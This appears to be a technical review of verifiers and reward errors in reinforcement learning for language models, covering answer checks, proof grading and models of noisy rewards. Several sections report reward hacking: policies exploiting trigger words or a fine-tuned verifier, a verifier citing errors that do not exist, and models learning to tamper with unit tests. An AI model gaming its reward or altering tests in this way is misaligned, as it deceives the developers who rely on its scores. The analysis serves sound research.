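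They then used each verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rule and 57.3 with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but training longer with the rule did not close the gap. The hybrid's advantage varied by benchmark. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 15.3 with the rule and 20.4 with the hybrid, while accuracy on OlympiadBench was nearly the same, at 42.2 and 42.5. These figures come from one result per verifier, taken at the best checkpoint, so some of the difference may be chance.

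Results on other data make it less likely that chance explains the whole gain. With a different model in the second stage, the hybrid beat the rule by 1.9 points on Skywork-OR1. On the science data, where the rule's recall was 0.47, the hybrid led by 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The larger gain is consistent with the lower recall, although the benchmarks differ too much to compare directly. But the policy learned to exploit one second-stage model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the role, so a hybrid can also fail.

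Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that works in the same way. It rechecks answers that Prime Verifier rejects and adds about 6% to training costs. They trained two Qwen models on 5,000 problems prone to false negatives, and average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other.

Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to verify. The general Qwen model improved from 58.6% to 68.7% on this set. On the other three benchmarks, its average rose by only about 0.2 points, and the mathematics model's by about 1.6. But Xu and colleagues graded those three with Prime Verifier, so correct answers in an unusual form still counted as wrong. There is good evidence that TinyV helps with answers that rules handle badly, but only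 weak evidence that it helps with ordinary ones.

Some developers tolerate low recall to keep precision high. *StudyBench* (2026) scores answers to 280 sub-problems with a rule, followed by a language model judge. On 6,720 attempts by Qwen3-8B, the rule accepted 739 and the judge accepted another 1,753. If the judge's verdicts are right, the rule's recall was 29.65%. The benchmark offers only the rule as a training reward and uses the judge only for its leaderboard.

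### When the answer is a matrix or a piecewise function

High recall in mathematics partly reflects the choice of problems. Xu and colleagues point out that developers often leave out problems whose answers are hard to verify, and most answers in DeepScaleR are shorter than ten tokens. Aggarwal and colleagues did the opposite with their Principia Collection, a training set of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions.

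Symbolic software can fail to match such answers because of differences that look trivial to a person. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the reference is −4*n*i and the response is −4i*n*. The comparison failed because the symbols are in a different order and the reference sets the imaginary unit in upright type. In another, the two answers are the same probability density with the factors written in a different order.

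Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 cases in which Math-Verify and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed, to find out which verifier to trust. Eight people labelled the cases, with two labels for each, and the researchers kept the 168 cases in which both labels agreed. o3 was right in 94.05% of these and Math-Verify in 5.95%. The 5.95% isn't Math-Verify's overall accuracy, because the test leaves out every case in which the two verifiers agreed.

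The original disagreements were chosen so that Math-Verify had accepted the answer in half of them and rejected it in the other half. Its reported precision and recall imply that 88 of the 168 remaining cases were wrong answers that it had accepted. This sample can't be used to estimate how common such false positives are, but the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured may not hold for these more complex answers.

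Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two sets of problems. The table gives average accuracy over benchmarks whose answers are mathematical objects, numbers or multiple-choice options. Before training, the average was 13.31.

| Training problems | Math-Verify | general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.67 | 29.93 | 30.45 |
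| Principia Collection | 16.30 | 9.54 | 31.80 |

On DeepScaleR, where many answers are numbers, the choice of verifier changes the result by less than two points. On the Principia Collection, the results with Math-Verify and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, differ by 15.5 points. Training with the smaller model, general-verifier, left the policy worse than before, although general-verifier agreed with the human labels in 82.74% of the disputed cases. Replacing a rule with a model therefore helps only if the model is good enough, and a static test may not show this.

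Training on the Principia Collection with Math-Verify as the verifier also lowered the policy's accuracy on problems with simple answers. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 5.5%, whereas training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier raised it to 22.7%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so this gap cannot be due to how well the benchmark's grader handles complex notation.

The experiment probably favours GPT-OSS-120B somewhat. That model wrote the Principia problems, its majority answers became the references, and it judged which of its answers were equivalent. It may therefore be unusually good at recognising answers that match these references, and another verifier of similar ability could do less well. However, this advantage would not explain why Math-Verify did so much better on DeepScaleR than on the Principia Collection. Some of that difference may come from the problems, but the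 strong result with GPT-OSS-120B shows that the policy could learn from them when the verifier compared answers well.

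## Why does exact match fail on long free-form text?

Simple programs fail to check answers that are matrices or piecewise functions, but each of those problems has one correct answer, which a good enough verifier can recognise in any notation. A letter, an explanation or a proof has no single correct text. If a developer stored one good text as the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for reproducing it, training would fail for three reasons: matches would be too rare to learn from, the check would reject nearly every good text, and any final answer a program could extract would leave out much of what makes a text good.

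### The chance of a match shrinks with every token

To reproduce a reference answer, the policy has to draw each of its tokens in order. If the reference $a^*$ has $n$ tokens, its probability after the prompt $x$ and the chain of thought $z$ is

$$\pi(a^*\mid x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a^*_t\mid x,z,a^*_{<t})$$

where $a^*_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that this product is also the average exact-match reward after that chain of thought, since a sampled answer earns a 1 only when it is the reference.

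Suppose, for simplicity, that every token of the reference has probability 0.95, regardless of the tokens before it. The table shows what happens as the reference gets longer. A group of eight rollouts has mixed rewards if it contains at least one match and at least one failure. This happens with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the probability that a single rollout matches.

| Tokens in the reference | Probability of a match | Chance of mixed rewards in a group of eight |
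|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 71% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.077 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 4.6% |
| 200 | 0.000035 | 0.03% |

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, which contain both matches and failures. At three tokens, 71% of groups are mixed and the other 29% consist entirely of matches. At 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, nearly all groups consist entirely of failures. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 512 rollouts per step, and a batch of that size would contain a match about once every 56 steps. To restore the 71% chance of a mixed group, the developer would need about 35,000 rollouts per prompt instead of eight.

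Real tokens vary in probability and depend on the tokens before them. The end of a long word is almost certain once the policy has begun it, while the first word of a sentence could be any of many words. The product formula accounts for dependence because each factor is conditional on the earlier tokens. Unequal probabilities don't change the argument, since the product depends only on their geometric mean.

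A mean token probability of 0.95 is optimistic for long text. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.62 on reference proofs, both before and after training on a reward equal to the reference's probability. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that mean was about 0.28. With that mean, the probability of reproducing a 200-token proof exactly is roughly $10^{-112}$.

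The same model learned well from exact match when the answers were short. Its accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 17.1% to 42.7% with a reward of 100 for a match, 10 for a wrong answer inside the required tags and 0 when the program could not find an answer. A proof would almost never match the reference, so the policy could learn only to use the tags. Kwiatkowski and colleagues state that exact-match training collapses on long answers, but their table of long-form results covers only the version that uses the probability itself as the reward.

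Success on moderately short text is therefore poor evidence of success on long text. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* that earlier methods that replaced the verifier with the policy's own probabilities used answers of nearly ten words. Ten words are about 13 tokens, so if the policy matches each token with probability 0.95, it would still reproduce such an answer about half the time.

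### A perfect writer would still score almost nothing

Even a policy that writes only excellent letters will rarely match the reference, so training it to write better would not fix a low match rate. If each letter has ten sentences, and each sentence has five equally good wordings, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, excellent letters, and the training data contain one of them. A policy that chooses among them at random will match the reference about once in 9.8 million attempts, and fewer than one in a million groups of eight attempts will contain a match.

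If these letters are 200 tokens long, the policy gives the reference's tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.92, lower than the 0.95 in the table. The policy is perfect, but it spreads its probability over all the good letters, so each one is improbable.

The check has perfect precision and a recall $R$ of about one in ten million. As before, the share of rejections that are wrong is $p(1-R)/(1-pR)$, where $p$ is now the share of rollouts that are good. Because $R$ is close to zero, this share is approximately $p$. A letter with a reward of 0 is about as likely to be good as any other letter from the same policy, so the reward carries almost no information about quality.

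The rare match would also reinforce the wrong behaviour. If one of eight equally excellent letters matched the reference, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others would get −0.38. The policy could maximise this reward only by producing the reference every time and never writing any of the other 9,765,624 letters. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model directly on the tokens of the reference, reinforces the same behaviour without having to wait for a match.

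Storing more references hardly helps. Three references would raise the perfect writer's match rate to one in 3.3 million, and a thousand would raise it to about one in 9,800. The developer would need about 810,000 references for a single prompt to have an even chance that at least one letter in a group of eight matches. Each new reference adds only one acceptable text to the list, while each extra sentence in the letter multiplies the number of good texts by five. The real number of good texts is even larger, because this count leaves out letters that put their points in a different order or make different points.

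Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and found that this improved their results, but they match keywords instead of whole texts. A language model picks out keywords that make up about 15% of each reference, and a program looks for them in the rollout. One keyword can appear in thousands of different wordings, so each extra reference can match far more rollouts than it would under exact match.

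Normalising text before comparing it can't make exact match work for long answers. Deleting the comma from 1,250 never changes the number, so a programmer can apply that rule everywhere. Few rules for rewording sentences are as safe. "You may take the tablets with food" and "you can take the tablets with food" are equivalent instructions, but replacing "may" with "must" changes the advice, and so does inserting "not". A rule loose enough to accept most good paraphrases would also accept texts in which one different word changes the meaning.

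### A right result does not certify a proof

Comparing only the endings of texts, as with the boxed number in the bottle problem, can fail to separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose the task is to prove that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. A good proof factors the expression into $(n-1)n(n+1)$ and uses the fact that three consecutive whole numbers always include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. A bad proof checks only the numbers from 1 to 10 before concluding that the claim holds. Both end with the same statement, which is already in the prompt. Comparing endings would therefore reward all eight rollouts, although none would be rewarded if the full proofs were compared.

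*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) calls final-answer rewards inapplicable to theorem proving for this reason. It also objects to them for problems with numerical answers, because a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors. It reports that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and often judge flawed proofs to be valid, even when the errors are obvious.

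Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They collected solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained with outcome rewards, to 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning, and different experts reviewed each annotation in three rounds. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

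| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary contest of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a dataset from NVIDIA | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

If the developer wants only right answers, a perfect answer check has a precision of 100% on these solutions. If the developer wants sound solutions, its precision is 49.6%. On the IMO problems it is zero, because none of the 13 right answers came from sound reasoning. (The paper's introduction also reports flaws in 57.7% of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions. The table gives the same figure for the share of right answers with sound reasoning, so one of the two may be a slip.)

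Grading just the final answer selects good reasoning only if unsound reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. The table implies that 88 of the 146 solutions were unsound, and that 59 of those (67%) still had the right answer. An unsound solution isn't necessarily a blind guess. One error type that Guo and colleagues recorded is asserting a pattern after checking only a few examples.

The 67% figure combines easy and hard problems, but GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so the figure doesn't show exactly how much the training signal weakens. If the rate were 67% for every prompt, sound solutions would still earn more reward than unsound ones, but only by about a third of a point on average.

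Models can also reach a right answer through what *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls "Miracle Steps", which are jumps to a correct result that the preceding reasoning doesn't support. The paper traces these jumps to answers that the model recalls. An exact-match reward gives such a jump full credit. In the paper's experiments, rewarding the whole reasoning trace consistently worked better than rewarding only the outcome.

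However, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500 the answer and the reasoning very rarely conflicted in any of the models tested. It attributes this to the large number of possible answers. MATH-500 problems are also much easier than olympiad problems, so models can more often solve them with sound reasoning.

The grading also differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each MATH-500 solution with a reference solution, whereas Guo and colleagues had people check each step for gaps. Language models can miss such gaps. When Guo and colleagues asked the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify flawed solutions in their dataset, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.9%. Problem difficulty and grading strictness probably both contribute to the disagreement, but the two studies don't show how much each matters. Together they suggest that a final-answer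 reward is a much better guide to reasoning on ordinary school problems than on olympiad problems, where it is a poor one.

### What a grade for the whole proof has to capture

To reward proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a language model, the verifier, to grade the full argument instead of checking a final answer. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it contains a fatal error or a critical gap. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs on this scale. The verifier then wrote an analysis of each proof, gave it a score $s'$, and received a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematician's score.

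This reward recreated the original problem in the verifier, because it depended only on the score at the end of the analysis. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while pointing to errors that did not exist, and still earn the full reward. The remedy was to add another grader, which judged whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. After training with this extra reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs, as measured by that grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

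Exact match can still serve as a first stage of training. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model, SU-01, with supervised fine-tuning and then two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round used 8,967 prompts with answers or structured outputs that a verifier could check reliably. The second added 16,287 prompts without such answers and used the DeepSeekMath-V2 model to grade complete solutions as 1 or 0, except in physics. Even on prompts with a checkable answer, the model now needed a valid derivation to earn a reward. Li and colleagues' reason for the change is that many olympiad solutions reach the right answer despite hidden gaps, unjustified steps or missing cases. They add that the proof grader costs more and is easier to exploit than an answer check.

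SU-01's results also show that models with similar answer accuracy can differ in proof quality. On benchmarks with checkable answers, it nearly matched the strongest model of similar size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On IMO-ProofBench, where graders assess whole proofs, it scored 57.6% without extra rounds of revision and substantially outperformed models of similar size. Comparing only final answers would have missed most of this difference. The models differ in much besides their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proof grading. Formal languages let a program check every step of a proof, but only if the policy writes the proof as code.

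### Partial success and several standards at once

Experts largely share a demanding standard for proofs, but most writing has to meet several standards, and a text can meet some and miss others. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a reply to a harmful request, which should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and suggest a safer alternative. No single phrase at the end of the reply could show whether it does all four. A reward of 1 or 0 for the whole reply would also give the same score to a reply that omits only the alternative and a reply that complies with the request.

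*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with small web applications. Many different programs can satisfy a request for an interactive page, and a program may look right but fail when the user clicks a button. The reward therefore has several levels. An application gets 0 if its format or source code is invalid and 0.1 if its code is valid but would fail to run. An application that passes these checks gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it violates and how seriously.

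GRPO can learn from graded rewards even when none of eight applications meets every requirement. An application with one minor fault might score 0.9 and one that doesn't open 0.1, whereas a reward given only to perfect applications would leave all eight at 0.

Long outputs are also hard to learn from even when the score is right. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so one faulty line in a long program makes all the correct lines less probable too. When an application scores below its group's average, Jin and colleagues give three times the usual weight to the code that their evaluation directly links to a fault. This requires locating the fault, which a comparison with a stored answer can't do.

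### What a verifier teaches about conversation

Many requests in conversation have no reference answer. A user who asks for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong may be happy with many different lists, and which one is best depends on preferences the user hasn't stated. Yin and colleagues tested whether training on checkable problems still helps with such requests. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the source of the prompts and the reward.

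The mathematics prompts were competition problems. The web prompts were questions, mostly from science and engineering, and a small language model compared the responses with reference answers. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, which only the reward model could score. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and win rates in two tests of conversation. AlpacaEval 2 compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length, while Arena-Hard compares them with those of an older GPT-4 model.

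| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule-based verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Model-based verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

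Training on mathematics with a verifier and training on chat with a reward model gave almost the same MATH500 accuracy, 79.8 and 79.2, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores were 29.9 and 61.2. The two runs differ in both prompts and reward, and changing one at a time helps separate their effects. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on mathematics prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 4.4 points. Then replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts raised it by another 26.9.

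The choice of prompts therefore accounts for most of the difference, but only the reward model could be used with the chat prompts, because they have no reference answers. The web questions are an intermediate case. They leave more room for good and bad explanations than competition problems do, and the reward model added 12.7 points on them. More checkable data did not make up the difference, since General-Reasoner-4B scored 30.3 even though its developers trained it with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions.

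The verifier run still improved on the base model, from 4.3 to 29.9, although it never received a reward for conversation. Most of this improvement probably reflects basic habits, such as answering the request and then stopping. The base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after verifier training. The gain also came early, with the run reaching 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after five of its 15 passes through the data. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama model that could already follow instructions. Verifier training on mathematics raised that model's AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

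The close MATH500 scores are weak evidence that the reward hardly matters in mathematics. Earlier Qwen models improved on that test even with random rewards, and on the harder AIME problems the verifier-trained model scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the chat-trained model. Further training can also undo some of the conversational gain. After the chat-trained model was trained further on mathematics with the verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score barely changed.

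The size of the conversational advantage is uncertain because the judge in both tests was a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same models on AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 8.9 and the model trained on chat with the reward model scored 21.9. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The chat model's score also depended on when training stopped. It was 45.1 after ten passes through the data and 61.2 after fifteen.

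The chat-trained model wrote longer responses, but length doesn't explain its whole advantage, because it still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. The advantage might also reflect preferences that the reward model and the judges share, which is harder to rule out because the study had no human raters.

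## What do wrong rewards do to training?

GRPO treats a mistaken reward like a correct one. In the bottle problem, three of eight rollouts reach 1250. If the verifier takes the last number in the text and cannot handle commas, it rejects the correct "1,250" and accepts a rollout that ends "the answer is 1440, not 1250". The group still has three ones and five zeros, so the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77, but two rollouts now have the wrong advantage. The average advantage falls from +1.29 to +0.60 for correct rollouts and rises from −0.77 to −0.36 for wrong ones, which reduces the gap between them from 2.07 to 0.96.

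Two rates determine the size of this gap. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which is the same as recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin. The careless verifier accepts two of three correct answers and one of five wrong ones, so its J is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. The gap in average advantage is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Here $\sigma$ is 0.484, which gives the 0.96 above.

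### When J is positive, zero or negative

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict the course of training. They sort the possible responses to a prompt into a few recurring methods, some correct and some wrong, which compete for probability. With one method of each kind, the share $p$ of correct rollouts changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \mathrm{FPR} + Jp$$

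$\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the share of rollouts that earn a reward. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether accuracy tends to rise or fall. If J is positive, training reinforces correct answers until the policy gives only those. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts at random. If J is negative, the policy ends up giving only wrong answers.

In this model, errors slow learning without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. Their formula gives that factor when half the rollouts are correct and the verifier misjudges a quarter of the correct rollouts and a quarter of the wrong ones. When 99% of rollouts are correct, progress with the same verifier is almost nine times slower than with a perfect one. A perfect verifier would give a reward of 0 only to the rare wrong rollout, which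 would get a very large penalty. This verifier also rejects a quarter of the correct rollouts, so the penalty for each rejected rollout is much smaller.

The model rests on strong assumptions. Reward errors occur independently, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. The policy must already solve the prompt occasionally, update steps are small, and groups are large enough for averages to be exact. Progress on one prompt doesn't affect another, and there is no Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty.

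Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They ran each program against unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems solved at the first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
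|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of every change fits the theory. The runs stopped while the noisy ones were still behind, so the claim that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy remains untested. The collapse at −0.1 is also much larger than the formula predicts for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because their software gave a reward of 0 to responses that reached the length limit, and a deteriorating policy may have written more of them.

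With a KL penalty, random errors in the reward should lower final accuracy as well as slow training. The penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point, so when the reward signal is weaker, training settles at a lower accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves this for random errors with a positive J, and shows that the policy still ends more accurate than it started.

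In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, the loss varied widely between models. With a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.4, Qwen3-4B finished at 24.9% on the MATH problems instead of 52.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. These runs did not use GRPO's clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised one noisy result by about 6 points. They also cite Lv's experiments, in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that a real training run will succeed.

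### Three verifiers compared

The same formula shows why a strict rule for short answers, exact match on long text, and a lenient judge fail so differently. In the table, the strict rule accepts 90% of correct short answers, close to the recall researchers have measured in mathematics, and no wrong ones. The exact-match check accepts only one of the 9,765,625 excellent letters from the earlier example. The judge is hypothetical and accepts 98% of good responses and 40% of bad ones.

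| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Advantage gap, half the rollouts good | Advantage gap, 5% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Strict rule, short answers | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 4.34 |
| Exact match, long text | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| Lenient judge | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.17 |

The strict rule does little harm at either level of difficulty. On the hard prompt, the judge gives 89% of its rewards to bad responses because there are so many of them. Each good response is still more likely than a bad one to earn a reward, so the update favours good responses on average, but the gap between good and bad responses is only about a quarter of what it would be with a perfect verifier.

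For exact match on long text, even the tiny gaps in the table are large overestimates. They are calculated for a group large enough to contain a match, which would then receive an enormous advantage. Groups of eight almost never contain a match, so their average gap is about 0.0000003. J is positive, and in theory the policy would eventually learn, but this would take too long to be practical.

The table also helps explain why false positives did more damage than false negatives in the Python experiment at the same J of 0.3. This was probably because training was still at an early stage. For a prompt with 12.8% correct rollouts, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. (In groups of eight, the two gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60.) At 87% accuracy, the order reverses. The formula therefore predicts that random false positives do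 more harm than random false negatives on hard prompts and less on easy ones. Rad and colleagues say the result supports their calculation of how quickly the last errors disappear, but in that calculation errors die out faster when there are no false negatives, so false positives should have done less damage.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Real verifiers rarely make errors at random. For example, a rule that rejects 1/2 when the reference is 0.5 will reject it every time. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the format or a particular word. The distinction matters because a policy can learn to produce or avoid a format, which changes the verifier's error rates during training.

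Suppose a verifier accepts decimals but rejects fractions, and half of the correct rollouts end in a fraction. The true-positive rate is 0.5, and J is also 0.5 if the verifier accepts no wrong answers. Each update makes correct decimals more probable and fractions less probable. If the policy switches entirely to decimals, J rises to 1 and the false negatives disappear, but the policy no longer writes fractions, even though they were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. A policy can adapt this way only if it can find a correct form that the verifier accepts. In one experiment they describe, a checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain, which stopped progress there.

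Systematic false positives, by contrast, lower J during training. Suppose a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, and 2% of wrong rollouts contain it. If the verifier is otherwise perfect, J starts at 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. But on a prompt that the policy solves one time in ten, rollouts with the word always earn a reward, while the others mostly fail. The update therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false-positive rate. Once every rollout contains the word, the false-positive rate is 1 and J is 0. All rollouts then earn the same reward, so the reward provides no gradient to reverse the change.

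*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used controlled arithmetic tasks to test verifiers that accept wrong answers containing a trigger word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a policy trained with a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy already used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

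When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. A Qwen model seemed to be collapsing, then began to recover after about 100 steps, although it did not reach the normal level within the run. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Once the policy can solve the problem often enough, solving it yields more reward than using an unreliable trigger.

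Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run on Python problems whose tests let faulty programs through. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2, and faulty programs' share of the rewards did not grow over 800 steps. The policy also cannot exploit wrong reference answers, because it cannot choose which problems have them. When researchers replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong and by 9.8 with all of them wrong.

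The policy's existing behavior also matters, since training can only reinforce a trick that the policy sometimes uses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which tampered with the tests. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two Qwen models were tampering with tests too, and their real performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, did so rarely or never.

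### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows how common they are, the rewards can be adjusted. Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct response gets an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would under a perfect verifier.

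The forward correction uses only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted response by that rate (here 0.2) and that of a rejected response by the rate minus one (here −0.8). These weights average zero for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the update lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises that of correct ones.

Neither correction works if a developer just puts the new rewards into GRPO, because its normalisation produces the same advantages as before, as it does for rewards of 1 and −1. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly, without the usual normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

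When errors are random and J is positive, the uncorrected update for a prompt already points in the right direction on average but is too small. These corrections mainly make the reward stronger relative to the KL penalty. In Dr. GRPO without clipping, and with the same pair of error rates for all prompts, a developer could get the same effect by multiplying the penalty's weight by J and dividing the learning rate by J.

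Correcting for wrong rewards has nevertheless produced some large gains. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the format of the response. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both kinds of format. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. In another test, a Llama model trained on uncorrected noisy rewards fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while both corrections kept it at about 74%.

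With a real rule-based verifier, the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. To estimate the false-negative rate, Cai and colleagues sent about a tenth of the rule's rejections to TinyV, the small verifier model from Xu and colleagues. For example, if a rule accepts 400 responses and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 5 of the 60 rejections it checks, then about 50 of the 600 rejected responses are probably correct. That makes about 450 correct responses in total, of which the rule rejected 11%. This assumes that TinyV is right and that the rule accepts no wrong answers.

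Part of this improvement may come from using more of the data rather than from correcting verifier errors. Ordinary GRPO ignores a group of rollouts whose rewards are all equal, but the forward correction still gives each rollout in the group a weight.

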